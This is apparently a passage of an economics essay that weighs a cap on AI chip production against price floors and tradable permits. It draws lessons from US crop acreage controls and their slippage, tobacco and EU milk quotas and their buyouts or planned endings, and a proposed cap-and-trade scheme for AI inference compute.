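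Weitzman leaves some considerations out of his formula, including political ones. If an agency sets a price while a legislature sets quantities, the price will be easier to adjust, but the agency may give in more easily to special interests. He suspects that badly chosen prices can cause disasters more often than badly chosen quantities, so a cautious planner might prefer quantities. People who want to cap chips because they fear a catastrophe would presumably prefer them too.

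### A floor under permits instead of chips

A government can combine a cap with a tax. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed this for pollution. Under the proposal, companies need tradable licences to pollute. The regulator pays companies for licences they don't use, which puts a floor under the licence price. It also lets them pollute beyond their licences if they pay a fixed penalty, which puts a ceiling on the price.

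The government might issue 5 million permits to produce AI chips, buy back unused permits for $10,000 each and charge $25,000 for each chip above the limit. With the original demand, a permit is worth $15,000, so producers make 5 million chips and use neither the buyback nor the penalty option. When demand is high, a permit would be worth $35,000 under a strict cap, so producers instead pay the $25,000 penalty on each extra chip and make 7 million in total.

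When demand is low, producers make only 2 million chips and sell 3 million permits back to the government for $30 billion. The chip price rises to $22,000, the price the government guaranteed in the earlier example. The buyback in effect pays companies to idle their capacity. It costs more than the $25.5 billion in the table because every company gets the same price for a permit, including companies that would have accepted less. In return, the government doesn't have to find out each factory's costs, and it ends up with cancelled permits instead of warehouses full of chips.

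Anyone who thinks more than 5 million chips would be dangerous would find the penalty hard to accept, because it lets rich companies buy their way past the limit. A government could drop the penalty and keep the buyback. The cap would then be strict when demand is high, and producers would have some protection when demand is low.

Weitzman later proposed a different combination, in which each company pays a tax plus a penalty for missing its own quantity target. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) compares this with its own schemes, which charge a company at a higher rate the more it pollutes. Rising charges help a regulator that doesn't know companies' costs, but they raise the total cost of cutting pollution because companies pay different rates on their last unit of pollution. With chips, a large efficient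 producer could pay more tax on its next chip than a small inefficient one.

### Would chipmakers need compensation?

In the example, the cap makes producers $55.5 billion a year better off if they receive the permits free, so they would need no further compensation for lost sales. They would want the cap, at least if they trusted the government not to tighten it too far.

Compensating Nvidia for selling half as many chips would cost about $40 billion a quarter if its prices stayed the same, but less if they rose. At its latest gross margin, Nvidia would earn the same gross profit on half the chips if its prices rose by about 75 per cent and it kept the extra money rather than losing it to TSMC or the memory makers. That price increase is large, but not absurd during a severe shortage.

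If the government auctioned the permits, it would collect the $75 billion itself. Producers would be left with $12.5 billion, down from $32 billion before the cap, and would have a reasonable case for compensation. The government could compensate them by giving them about 1.3 million of the 5 million permits free. How producers fare under the cap therefore depends mainly on who gets the permits.

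*Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes a plan to limit the growth of robot and compute production to a factor of four each year. Under that plan, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs around $200,000, so the permits would be worth about $16 trillion in total. The commentator thinks $200,000 is too low.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's objection to the plan's "state-administered scarcity rents". He is right that any binding cap creates rents, and officials who hand out permits worth billions will attract lobbyists. Auctioning the permits would at least give the money to the public. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that if AI can do all essential work, physical capital such as compute will become the main limit on growth and its owners will receive nearly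 all income. Giving away permanent rights to make chips could then be a very expensive mistake.

A cap hurts many people who don't make chips. In the example, buyers lose $78 billion a year, more than the entire scarcity rent. Companies that already own AI chips are partly protected because their chips rise in value, but a new AI company with no chips gets no such protection. If each of 20 million existing chips gained $6,000 in value, their owners would gain $120 billion in total.

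Suppliers could also do badly. Wallace argues that most of the gain from restricting supply goes to whoever owns the restricted input, such as land or a permit, while everyone else faces lower demand. He cites a study of North Carolina tobacco farms from 1940 to 1960, in which the farms' real returns rose by 500 per cent while sharecroppers' earnings only kept pace with those in other occupations.

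If Nvidia held the permits, ASML would sell fewer lithography machines and construction companies would build fewer data centres, and neither would get a share of the rent to make up for it. TSMC might do better, because Nvidia has no comparable manufacturer to switch to, so TSMC could demand a higher price for each wafer. Memory makers could move some production back to ordinary memory, although probably at a lower profit.

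A sudden cap would do more harm than one that companies could plan for. If it took effect next month, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it had committed to buy but couldn't use, and TSMC and the memory makers would lose sales they were counting on to pay for new factories. Several years' notice would avoid much of this loss, and a one-time payment could cover the rest.

None of this is a good argument for a price floor. The floor pays out when demand is weak, and the cap may not be restricting anyone then. In the example, producers want to make only 4 million chips in the slump, and the law allows 5 million. They lose money because demand has fallen, which could happen in any industry, so a floor would compensate them for a loss the cap didn't cause.

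A government might still want a floor to keep factories open in countries that accept inspections, or to win the support of chipmakers that fear a slump. A permit buyback would serve both purposes without putting more chips into use. But if the government only needs the chipmakers' consent, giving them free permits would probably be enough. The government would then lose auction revenue, but it wouldn't have to promise to pay for a slump of unknown size.

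## Paying farmers to plant less: American crop controls

American farm policy was one of the longest trials of a supply limit combined with a price floor. From 1933 onwards, the government often paid farmers to plant fewer acres and usually promised them a minimum price as well. The price floor weakened the acreage limit because a good price gave farmers a reason to grow more on each acre they still planted. Economists have measured how much of the planned reduction was lost to these higher yields.

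### The 1933 act

American farmers lost export sales after the First World War, and the Depression then hit them especially hard. Between 1929 and 1932 farm prices fell by more than half, while the prices farmers paid fell by only 32 per cent, according to *History of Agricultural Price-Support and Adjustment Programs, 1933-84*, from the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA's) Economic Research Service. Over a fifth of working Americans had farm jobs, and farm income per head was a third of that elsewhere, according to Choices' *80 Years of Farm Bills*. Farmers couldn't raise prices individually, because one farm's harvest is too small to affect the price and a farmer who planted less would just sell less.

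The government first tried to hold crop prices up without limiting production. In 1929 Congress gave a new Federal Farm Board $500 million to lend to farmers' cooperatives and to finance purchases of surplus crops. Prices kept falling, partly because the slump was worldwide and partly because the board had no power over planting. In December 1932 the board's members asked Congress for a way to regulate acreage or the quantities that farmers sold.

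Congress responded in May 1933 with the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which aimed to restore the purchasing power that crops had in 1909–14, a standard later called parity. To find the parity price of wheat, officials took its average price in those years, 88.4 cents a bushel, and raised it by the same percentage as the prices farmers paid had risen since then. By June 1942 that increase was 52 per cent, so parity was $1.34. Wheat was selling for 95.7 cents, or 71 per cent of parity. The formula ignored improvements in farming, so it could produce a high parity price even when wheat had become cheaper to grow. Congress revised it in 1948, partly for this reason.

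Under the wheat programme, a farmer signed a contract to cut acreage by a percentage that the Secretary of Agriculture chose, which was 15 per cent for the 1934 crop and 10 per cent for 1935. In return, the government paid about 30 cents a bushel on 54 per cent of the farm's average output in 1928–32, which represented the share of wheat that Americans used rather than exported. A farm with an average crop of 1,000 bushels would have received about $162 a year. Because the payment depended on past output, the farmer couldn't increase it by growing more.

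The government paid for this by taxing companies that processed the crops, such as wheat millers. Millers could try to recover the tax by charging more for flour, so consumers probably paid a good part of it.

By the time Congress acted, cotton was already growing, and the stock left over from earlier years was three times its normal size. In the summer of 1933 the government paid growers to plough up about 10 million acres, a quarter of the crop. Wheat and corn farmers did not have to do the same because bad weather had already reduced their harvests. The government also bought about 6.2 million pigs and 222,000 sows for slaughter. It gave about 100 million pounds of the pork to people on relief, and pigs that were uneconomic to process for food were turned into grease and animal feed. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, called destroying a growing crop "a shocking commentary on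 civilization" but defended it as a way to clear up past overproduction.

Growers who had signed voluntary contracts to plant less cotton soon worried that their neighbours would plant more and benefit from the higher price. In April 1934, within a year of the programme's start, Congress made the limits compulsory by giving each grower a quota and heavily taxing any cotton above it, provided that two-thirds of growers voting approved.

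The government added a price floor in October 1933 through nonrecourse loans. A farmer could borrow 10 cents for each pound of cotton, or 45 cents for each bushel of corn, with the crop as security. If the market price rose above the loan rate, the farmer sold the crop and repaid the loan. If it didn't, the farmer kept the money and the government took the crop. Corn farmers could borrow only if they agreed to reduce their 1934 crop.

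The Supreme Court struck down the production contracts and the processing tax in January 1936. Congress then offered to pay farmers to plant grasses and legumes that improved the soil in place of crops that exhausted it. Farmers took the payments, but total planting of the main crops still rose.

### What raised prices in the 1930s

Farm income was more than 50 per cent higher in 1935 than in 1932. The Economic Research Service estimates that government payments accounted for about a quarter of the gain in average cash income over 1933–35. Most of the rest presumably came from higher prices, and crop controls were only one reason prices rose.

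Drought also cut the wheat crops of 1933 and 1934, and the first wheat contracts didn't reduce planting until the 1934 crop. The effect of drought was clearest in 1936 and 1937. Farmers planted more in 1936, but a severe drought kept the harvest small. When normal weather returned the next year, surpluses came back and prices fell. This suggests that drought had caused much of the reduction in supply that the government hoped to achieve with its payments.

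Monetary policy also raised prices. Roosevelt took the dollar off gold in 1933, and by early 1934 he had raised the official gold price from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. A foreign buyer with gold could then get 69 per cent more dollars for it. If the world price of cotton in gold had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the American price from 6.5 cents a pound, its 1932 level, to about 11 cents. The effect was probably smaller, since Britain and some other buyers had already left the gold standard. USDA officials described the cotton loans as a way for growers to wait for the crop controls and the cheaper dollar to raise prices.

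Cotton is probably the best case for the controls, because growers destroyed a quarter of the crop. But the United States exported a lot of cotton, so the cheaper dollar would have raised its price too, and it's hard to say how much of the increase came from each. The loans made less difference to corn, at least after the first year, since its market price was above the loan rate in both 1934 and 1935.

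### Full granaries

Congress passed a second Agricultural Adjustment Act in 1938, which made the floor more permanent. Farmers who complied could borrow against their corn, wheat or cotton, and the wheat and cotton loans were set at 52 to 75 per cent of parity. The government had to offer these loans if prices fell too low or the harvest was too large. It would store the crops it acquired and release them in bad years, a plan its supporters called the ever-normal granary. The Department of Agriculture estimated that cotton would have fallen to 4 or 5 cents a pound in 1938 without the loan rate of 8.3 cents.

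The act also let the government impose marketing quotas when supplies became excessive. According to Ericksen and Collins in *Effectiveness of Acreage Reduction Programs*, wheat supplies were excessive when they exceeded 135 per cent of a year's use. If two-thirds of the growers voting approved a quota, it bound every grower, and those who exceeded it paid stiff penalties. In practice the government usually limited acres rather than bushels, and Ericksen and Collins think this is one reason the controls failed in the long run.

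The controls seemed to work at first. Farmers sowed almost 81 million acres of wheat in 1937 and about 63 million in 1938. But yields began to rise, especially for corn, as farmers switched to hybrid seed. Production fell much less than acreage, and farm prices dropped about 20 per cent from 1938 to 1940. The Second World War then turned the government's embarrassing stocks of wheat, corn and cotton into a valuable reserve.

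The surpluses returned after the war. Congress had raised price supports to around 90 per cent of parity to encourage wartime production, and kept them there for the main crops through 1954. Wheat yields rose from 17 bushels an acre in 1945 to 26.1 in 1960. For much of this time the law barred officials from cutting the national wheat allotment below 55 million acres. That much land would produce about 940 million bushels at the 1945 yield and more than 1.4 billion at the 1960 yield.

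Farmers also used the land they took out of a controlled crop to grow more sorghum, barley and soybeans, some of which competed with corn as animal feed. In 1956 the government created the Soil Bank, which paid farmers to leave land out of crops altogether. Its program for quick reductions covered 21.4 million acres in 1957, but farmers mostly offered poor land, and Congress ended the program after 1958. The government gave up on acreage limits for corn in 1959. By 1960 the country had 1.8 billion bushels of corn left over from earlier harvests, and enough wheat in storage to last more than a year.

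In 1961 the Kennedy administration offered corn and sorghum growers more generous payments to idle at least a fifth of their acreage. This time grain stocks fell sharply. Wheat growers voted against compulsory controls in 1963, and voluntary programmes for wheat and feed grains continued until foreign demand surged in the early 1970s. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1972 and 1974. American farmers idled 61.5 million acres in 1972 and almost none in 1974.

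### Payment in kind

The boom ended in the early 1980s. Exports fell in 1982 just as farmers harvested record wheat and corn crops, and grain stocks passed their 1960s peaks. The Reagan administration had too much grain and wanted to spend less, so it decided to pay farmers in grain to plant less. It aimed to idle a large area without raising the cost of farm programmes, according to the Economic Research Service's *An Initial Assessment of the Payment-in-Kind Program* (1983).

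Each farm had a base acreage for each crop, which depended on how much of that crop it had recently planted. To qualify for any price support, farmers had to leave part of the base unplanted. They could then idle another 10 to 30 per cent of the base in exchange for crops from public stocks. Wheat growers received 95 per cent of what that extra land would normally have yielded, and growers of corn, sorghum, rice and cotton received 80 per cent.

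Under the programme, farmers idled about 48 million of the 212 million acres that USDA had expected them to plant in these five crops, according to GAO's *Department of Agriculture's Acquisition and Distribution of Commodities* (1984). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.) Other programmes brought the total idle area to 78 million acres. So many farmers joined that the government didn't have enough of four of the five crops to pay them, and had to buy more from farmers who had used their harvests as security for government loans.

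Corn production fell by half in 1983, from 8.2 billion bushels to 4.2 billion, but much of that was due to the worst drought since the 1930s. Farmers harvested 51.5 million acres, down from 72.7 million. At the 1982 yield, that land would have produced about 5.8 billion bushels, so low yields account for about two-fifths of the fall. Farmers who had idled most of their land sold their government grain at good prices, while many in the drought areas who had stayed out of the programme lost heavily.

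The programme cost about $10 billion, mostly paid in crops, according to GAO's *The Department of Agriculture's 1983 Payment-in-Kind Program* (1985). It reduced production and stocks, but USDA had set no numerical targets, so it's hard to say whether it achieved what officials wanted. GAO's *1983 Payment-in-Kind Program Overview* (1985) faults the department for exempting these payments from a legal limit of $50,000 per farmer. The Congressional Research Service (1983) reported concern about the cost and about continuing such a massive programme over the long term.

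### Measuring slippage

Output nearly always fell by a smaller percentage than the share of cropland that farmers idled, an effect agricultural economists call slippage. It occurs because total harvested acreage falls by less than the acreage farmers idle, and because farmers grow more on each acre still in production.

Ericksen and Collins measured the loss on acreage by comparing annual changes in idle land with annual changes in harvested land from 1982 to 1984. In 1983, farmers idled 30.1 million more acres of corn land than the year before but harvested only 21.2 million fewer, so the programme was 70 per cent effective at reducing corn acreage. The average over the three years was 76 per cent for corn and 62 per cent for wheat. This method counts every change in planting as an effect of the programme, including changes that farmers would have made anyway.

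Much of this slippage came from farmers outside the programme, who planted more because they expected other people's cuts to raise the price. In 1982 farmers signed up 78 per cent of the country's corn base but complied on only 29 per cent of it. They could drop out without penalty, and the high enrolment may have persuaded them that prices would be good. Those who did not comply planted 9 per cent more than their base.

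The rules also let participants get credit for idling land without planting less. A farm's 1982 base for each crop was either its 1981 acreage or its average for 1980 and 1981, whichever was higher. Suppose a farm had 50 acres of corn and 150 of wheat in 1980, then 100 of each in 1981. Its base would be 100 acres for corn and 125 for wheat, although it had only 200 acres in total. Wheat growers could also count land that they would have rested that year anyway. Outright cheating seems to have been a smaller problem. A USDA audit of the 1983 programmes found that 11 per cent of the farms studied had broken the rules, for example by misreporting their acreage.

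Love and Foster, in *Commodity Program Slippage Rates for Corn and Wheat*, measured the other part of slippage, the increase in yields. They define it as

s = −(ΔY / Y) ÷ (ΔΠ / Π)

Y is the average yield per acre, and Π is the share of a crop's land that farmers plant rather than idle. A slippage rate of 50 per cent means that if this share falls by 10 per cent, yield rises by about 5 per cent and production falls by only about 5.5 per cent.

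Love and Foster used American data from 1964 to 1986 to estimate how yields depended on the share planted, fertiliser, rainfall, temperature and a steady trend for better technology. They also estimated equations for how much farmers plant and how much fertiliser they use, because farmers make these decisions at about the same time and in response to many of the same prices. They estimated slippage rates of 48 to 58 per cent for corn and 29 to 37 per cent for wheat. Norton had earlier estimated 31 per cent for corn and 34 per cent for wheat, without accounting for the link between the decisions.

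Ericksen and Collins estimate that idling a tenth of the corn land cuts harvested acreage by about 7.6 per cent and raises yields by about 3 per cent, which together would shrink the crop by just under 5 per cent. With Love and Foster's estimate for yields, the crop would shrink by only about 3 per cent. Similarly, in 1983, when the drought largely missed wheat, farmers idled extra wheat land equal to 31 per cent of the previous year's harvested area, but the crop shrank by only about 12 per cent.

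Economists know more about the size of slippage than about its causes. The usual explanation for the higher yields is that farmers idled their worst fields and took better care of the rest, with more fertiliser and more of their own time. A USDA study in the 1960s found that idle land was about 90 per cent as productive as planted land for wheat and 82 per cent for corn. But Hoag, Foster and Babcock (1993), in *Field-Level Measurement of Land Productivity and Program Slippage*, studied individual fields in six North Carolina counties from 1985 to 1988 and found that farmers' choice of poor land explained relatively little of the increase. The evidence on fertiliser is also weak. Love and Foster found that changes in its use moved yields by less than 1 per cent a year, although their data couldn't separate the effects of fertiliser and technology very well.

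Slippage can also bring new land into farming. For every 100 acres that farmers in the central United States retired under the Conservation Reserve Program, a later scheme, they converted 20 acres of other land to crops, according to Wu's *Slippage Effects of The Conservation Reserve Program*.

### Who gained

Landowners made the largest lasting gains because they owned the restricted input. Ericksen and Collins point out that a tenant who gets a higher price for wheat may lose much of the benefit to higher rent. Someone who buys the farm later pays for the future benefits upfront in the price of the land, and so will fight any attempt to abolish them.

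Sharecroppers, who worked a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop, had even less protection. A landowner who ploughed up a quarter of the cotton needed fewer people to tend and pick it. Many Southern landowners evicted sharecropping families in these years, though tractors and the Depression also contributed. Congress evidently knew about the danger, because in 1934 it restricted sugar growers' ability to reduce the number of their sharecroppers, and the 1938 act included rules to protect tenants' share of the payments.

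The government also paid many farmers more than they would have accepted, because it offered everyone the same rate. Ericksen and Collins give the example of a farmer with poor yields and high costs who would idle wheat land for $1.80 a bushel but receives $2.70, while a more efficient neighbour wouldn't join for less than $2.87. The largest windfalls therefore went to the least efficient producers. Competitive bidding can reduce this overpayment. In 1983 wheat growers could offer to idle their whole base for a payment of their choice, and the accepted bids averaged 86 per cent of a normal crop, compared with the standard payment of 95 per cent. According to one estimate, using bids to find the cheapest land could have achieved the 1978 reductions for 25 per cent less.

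Farm suppliers lost business. USDA expected payment in kind to cut farmers' spending on seed, fertiliser, fuel, machinery and other supplies by about $5 billion. To protect local economies, it limited how much of each crop's land farmers could idle in any one county.

### The case for bringing supply management back

Some farm advocates still want public crop reserves and a minimum price that rises with inflation. A 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that low prices force farmers to produce more, with more chemicals, just to pay their bills, and that cheap corn and soybeans favour huge indoor livestock operations over family farms. It recommends that the government buy surplus crops at the parity price after good harvests and sell them when food is scarce. The article says this approach worked during the New Deal, until both parties abandoned it in the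 early 1950s. It adds that the Trump administration already accepts the principle for oil and minerals.

The argument about reserves has some merit, since the stocks of the late 1930s were useful in the Second World War. A farmer with large debts may also plant every available acre when prices are low. But high price supports didn't end abruptly in the early 1950s, and surpluses kept growing while the supports were in force.

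Ericksen and Collins set out the main economic objections in the 1980s. High price supports lead to costly surpluses, and if they also hold the American price above the world price, foreign farmers take the export sales. American farmers harvested about as many acres of wheat in 1984 as in 1977, but Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community together added about 24 million acres. America's share of the world wheat trade fell from 48 per cent to about 37 per cent in three years, although the strong dollar was probably partly responsible.

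### When acreage limits reduced output

The 1978 wheat programme worked best. Farmers set aside almost 10 million acres, and the harvested area fell by 10 million. About 70 per cent of the acreage was in the programme, so few farmers outside it could plant more in response. Growers who also raised corn had to meet the requirements for both crops, which made it harder to move wheat onto corn land. That year's corn programme failed. It included a cash payment that rose with the amount of corn a farmer planted, and the harvested area grew even though farmers idled 6.1 million acres.

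Higher yields offset a smaller share of large acreage cuts than of small ones. Love and Foster built this into their model, reasoning that farmers who idle more land eventually have to give up good fields too, but they couldn't show statistically that this model fitted better than the alternatives. Large cuts also need high participation, which is expensive. When the $50,000 payment limit applied to cotton in 1984, farmers enrolled only 28 per cent of the base acreage in California, where farms were big and productive, compared with 74 per cent elsewhere.

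The baseline also had to stay fixed. Farmers learned to plant more in some years to enlarge the base used for later payments. The national wheat base doubled from 45.5 million acres in 1970 to 91 million in 1984, more than farmers had ever planted.

Even a well-designed acreage limit lost its effect over the years as yields rose. The obvious solution was to limit bushels instead of acres, and the Kennedy administration proposed compulsory bushel limits in 1961. Most farm organisations opposed them, partly because nothing guaranteed that farmers would be paid for producing less, and the plan never got out of committee.

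## Quotas that can be sold: tobacco, milk and compute permits

Most farm organisations opposed the limits on bushels that the Kennedy administration proposed in 1961, but tobacco growers accepted limits on pounds. The American government had restricted tobacco acreage since the 1930s, and from 1965 it also limited how many pounds of flue-cured tobacco, the main type used in cigarettes, each farm could sell. A grower who got more leaf from an acre could fill the quota with less land but couldn't sell more, so rising yields no longer weakened the limit. But a right to sell a fixed quantity at a high price is valuable property, so its owners are reluctant to give it up.

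### A cap joined to a floor

According to Womach's *Tobacco Price Support* (2004), tobacco growers voted every three years on whether they wanted a guaranteed price, and if they did, they had to accept marketing quotas too. USDA estimated how much leaf American and foreign buyers would take at a price above the guaranteed one, then divided that amount among quota owners.

Each lot of tobacco went to the highest bidder at auction if the bid beat a guaranteed price, which in 2004 was $1.69 a pound for flue-cured tobacco and $1.87 for burley, the other main cigarette type. Otherwise, a growers' cooperative paid the guaranteed price with money borrowed from the government, stored the leaf and sold it later to repay the loan. The cap was supposed to keep the market price above this floor, so the cooperative had to buy large amounts only when officials had misjudged demand or the quality was poor.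 The grain programmes relied much more on their price floors, which is why they filled so many warehouses.

The tobacco programme was also meant to cost taxpayers little. From 1982 growers and buyers had to cover any losses on stored tobacco through a charge on each pound, and administration cost about $22 million a year. But when losses on the 1999 crop threatened to become too large for the industry to cover, Congress took over the stocks at a cost of $625 million. It also gave growers about $860 million in emergency aid in those years, partly because their quotas were shrinking.

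The quotas were shrinking because foreign tobacco was cheaper and getting better. The guaranteed price followed a formula based on past prices and growers' costs, not on what Brazilian farmers charged. *The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) reports that American exports of the two main types fell by 28 per cent between 1997 and 2004. The foreign share of the tobacco in American-made cigarettes rose from 38 per cent in 1995 to nearly 60 per cent in 2004. Congress had tried to stop this in 1994 by limiting foreign leaf to a quarter of each manufacturer's tobacco, but new trade rules soon forced it to replace the limit with a weaker one. Health worries and cigarette taxes also reduced demand.

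USDA cut the burley quota by 54 per cent and the flue-cured quota by 47 per cent between 1996 and 2004 to keep the price up. Farmers who had paid for barns and machinery then bid against each other to rent the remaining quota. One local farm adviser estimated that quota rents rose 65 per cent between 1997 and 2001. The higher rents made American leaf even more expensive. Capehart (2005), in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*, calls this a downward spiral.

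The government handled the same problem differently in a similar programme for peanuts. In 1996 it lowered the growers' guaranteed price and kept the quota roughly steady. When demand falls, any programme that combines a cap with a floor and has no public money must either lower the floor or tighten the cap. If it tightens the cap, producers outside the programme gain the sales that its members lose.

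### What a quota is worth

Quotas originally belonged to particular farms. After 1962 farmers could rent or buy a quota without farming the land it came from, although usually only within the same county. Retired farmers kept their quotas and rented them out, and their children inherited them. By 2004 more than 350,000 people owned tobacco quota but only 57,000 farms grew tobacco, according to Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra's *Removal of Government Controls Opens Peanut and Tobacco Sectors to Market Forces* (2009). (Capehart puts the number of owners at about 437,000.) Growers rented the quota for about 60 per cent of the crop, so much of the benefit of high prices went to people who no longer grew tobacco.

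The value of a quota comes from the scarcity rent. As an invented example, suppose tobacco sells for $1.70 a pound and costs $1.20 to grow, including a normal return for the farmer. Competition among farmers will then push the rent of a quota up to about 50 cents a pound each year. The price of owning the quota outright is roughly

V = R / (r + h)

where R is the yearly rent, r is the interest rate and h is the chance each year that the government abolishes the programme without compensation. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and no risk of abolition, the quota is worth $10 a pound. If owners see a 5 per cent chance of abolition each year, it is worth only $5. Owners therefore have a good reason to spend money on lobbying even in years when nobody is proposing to change anything.

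The formula also shows why such programmes are hard to end. Someone who received a quota free in the 1930s gained its whole value. A farmer who later buys it for $10 a pound, with money borrowed at 5 per cent, owes 50 cents a pound in interest each year. The interest cancels the benefit of the high tobacco price, so the farmer earns only an ordinary living, but would still lose the $10 a pound if the quota were abolished. Economists call this the transitional gains trap, because the first owners get the gains and whoever holds the quota at the end bears the losses from reform.

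Congress bought out the tobacco quotas in 2004. Quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota, about four times the guaranteed price of a pound of flue-cured leaf, and growers received $3 for each pound they had been producing. These payments came to $9.6 billion over ten years, and another $500 million went to cooperatives and the disposal of surplus tobacco. Tobacco manufacturers and importers paid for all of this in proportion to their market shares. The Senate's version would have cost $12 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

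Womach (2005) reports that the campaign for a buyout gained momentum when anti-smoking and public health groups joined the farmers. Ending the quotas would make tobacco less scarce and therefore cheaper, but even a large change in the price of leaf would hardly change the price of a pack of cigarettes. The whole American crop was worth about $1.6 billion in 2003, while American consumers were spending about $88 billion a year on tobacco products. AI chips are a much larger part of the cost of computing power, so people who worry about AI would have more reason to defend a chip cap than health groups had to defend tobacco quotas.

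The market adjusted quickly after the buyout. Tobacco prices fell by about 20 per cent, less than the 30 to 40 per cent that Capehart had thought possible. The number of farms growing the two main types dropped from about 50,000 in 2004 to 15,500 in 2007, and the average flue-cured farm grew from 33 acres of tobacco to 84. Total production fell substantially at first, though economists had expected it to rise. Many older growers had probably stayed in business only to collect the payment. Exports then recovered. The buyout is a poor guide to what would happen if a government lifted a cap on AI chips during a shortage, because the tobacco quotas limited a product for which demand was falling.

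### Milk quotas and a planned ending

The European Community, later the European Union (EU), began with a price floor for milk and added a cap when the floor became too expensive. It guaranteed dairy farmers a price well above the world price, regardless of demand, according to Agriland's *10 things you need to know about milk quota abolition*. Output outgrew demand throughout the 1970s, and the Community often paid exporters to sell the surplus abroad, which lowered prices for farmers elsewhere. In March 1984 its member governments agreed to milk quotas.

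Farmers who exceeded their quota paid a charge called the superlevy. By 2015 it was about €28 per 100 kilograms, not much less than a typical farmer received for the milk, so farmers earned almost nothing from milk above the quota. After a change to the original rules, farmers paid only if their country had exceeded its national quota. A farmer could then overproduce and owe nothing if enough others had produced less than their quotas. This let a country use its full quota without farmers having to trade quotas, but they couldn't be sure what they owed until the national total was known.

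The penalty still affected production in the last months of the system. In early 2015, several countries, including Denmark, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, were reducing production to lower their superlevy bills, according to *The end of milk quotas*, a guide from the NFU, the farmers' union for England and Wales.

The EU ended its milk quotas without a buyout on the scale of the American one. In 2003 it set an end date twelve years ahead, when the quotas would expire automatically unless governments renewed them. It also raised the quotas by 2 per cent in 2008/09 and by 1 per cent in each of the next five years, about 7 per cent in total, to give farmers a "soft landing" (Rural News Group, 2015). Where farmers already produced less than their national quota, the increase made quota worth even less, so its owners had little left to lose when the system ended on 31 March 2015.

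Milk prices were low that year, and many people blamed the end of quotas. CAP Reform's *Is the removal of quotas responsible for the increase* (2015) lists other causes, such as Russia's ban on European dairy products and weaker demand from China. EU output had also been growing since 2008, well before the quotas ended. Martin Thorsøe, a researcher at Aarhus University, said in Dairy Global's *What's the impact on EU when milk quotas ended?* that production rose in Denmark but fell in virtually all the other countries, and that many Danish farmers struggled with less stable prices. His claim about other countries is hard to reconcile with Ireland and the Netherlands, where farmers expanded rapidly as soon as they could. Ending the quotas probably let output move to the places where farmers had most wanted to expand, with a smaller effect on the total.

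An end date would make an even bigger difference to permits for AI chips. In the hypothetical chip market described earlier, a cap of 5 million chips a year created a scarcity rent of $15,000 a chip. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent right to make one chip a year would be worth $300,000, and all 5 million rights would be worth $1.5 trillion. If everyone knew that the cap would last only three years, each right would be worth about $41,000 and the total would be about $200 billion. A government could also sell one-year permits with no right of renewal, so nobody would have a long-lived asset to protect.

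Selling permits doesn't remove all the political difficulty, because somebody gets the revenue. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, governments auction permits to build robots and compute, let companies trade them, and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* likens this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and notes that it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies must pay before they build.

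The dividend reaches $45,000 in 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*. That is roughly the total value of the American robot permits that year, $16 trillion, divided among about 350 million people. Voters who had come to rely on such a payment would have much more to lose from lifting the cap than tobacco quota owners did. They might well insist on keeping the cap after the danger had passed.

### Permits for running AI models

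Tradable permits could also apply to the use of chips instead of their production. In 2026 some researchers proposed a cap-and-trade system for AI that would limit the electricity that companies use for inference (running finished models for customers). They want to reduce emissions and help small, efficient companies compete with large ones. They leave out training because they think a cap on all computation would be too harsh on research.

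They support the proposal with a small mathematical model. A company chooses x, the number of FLOP it uses in a year, to maximise

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

The term x^(−k) stands for the errors its models still make, which shrink as it uses more computation. The number k determines how quickly they shrink, and a is the cost of each FLOP. The company should keep adding computation until the benefit of one more FLOP, kx^(−k−1), has fallen to its cost, a. Solving for x gives

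x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose the government gives the company enough free permits for F FLOP, and companies can trade permits at a price of b per FLOP. Each FLOP the company uses is one it can't sell a permit for, so its real cost is a + b. The company now chooses

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

If k, a and b all equal 1, its computation falls from 1 to the square root of one half, or about 0.71.

The number of permits, F, does not affect the answer. The company would use 0.71 whether the government gave it half a unit of permits or fifty, as long as the permit price stayed at 1. In this model permits affect computation only through their price, so a tax of b per FLOP would have the same effect.

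In a real market the price depends on how many permits exist. Suppose all companies are identical and each gets F permits. They can't all be sellers, so if the cap restricts them, each ends up using exactly F, and the price has to be

b = kF^(−(k+1)) − a

With k and a still equal to 1, a cap of 0.71 gives a permit price of 1, and a cap of 0.5 gives a price of 3. If the cap is 1 or more, permits are worthless and companies use as much computation as before. The researchers' proof that cap-and-trade always reduces computation therefore depends on assuming a positive permit price, which means assuming the government has set a tight enough cap.

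They also find that a company can end up better off under the scheme. With the same numbers, this happens when it gets more than about 0.83 units of free permits. Since it uses only 0.71, it must be selling the rest to another company. If every company gets 0.71, nobody trades and all of them are slightly worse off than without a cap.

The model has no customers, so it leaves out the higher prices companies can charge when a cap makes AI services scarce. With those prices, the industry as a whole might gain at its customers' expense. The model also covers a single year, so companies can't save permits or invest in better equipment.

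The way permits are handed out could undo much of the effect. A company's allowance would equal its recent computation, multiplied by a benchmark for energy used per FLOP and an adjustment factor that regulators could lower for, say, companies that burn fossil fuels. The researchers want permits to be free because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, and they tie the number of permits to past use so that a company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't get the same as a start-up. But a company that runs more computation this year would get more permits later. If its energy use per FLOP matches the benchmark, it eventually gets back every permit it uses. The extra cost b disappears, apart from the delay in getting the permits back, and the company goes back to using 1 unit. American farmers responded to a similar rule by planting more to enlarge their base acreage.

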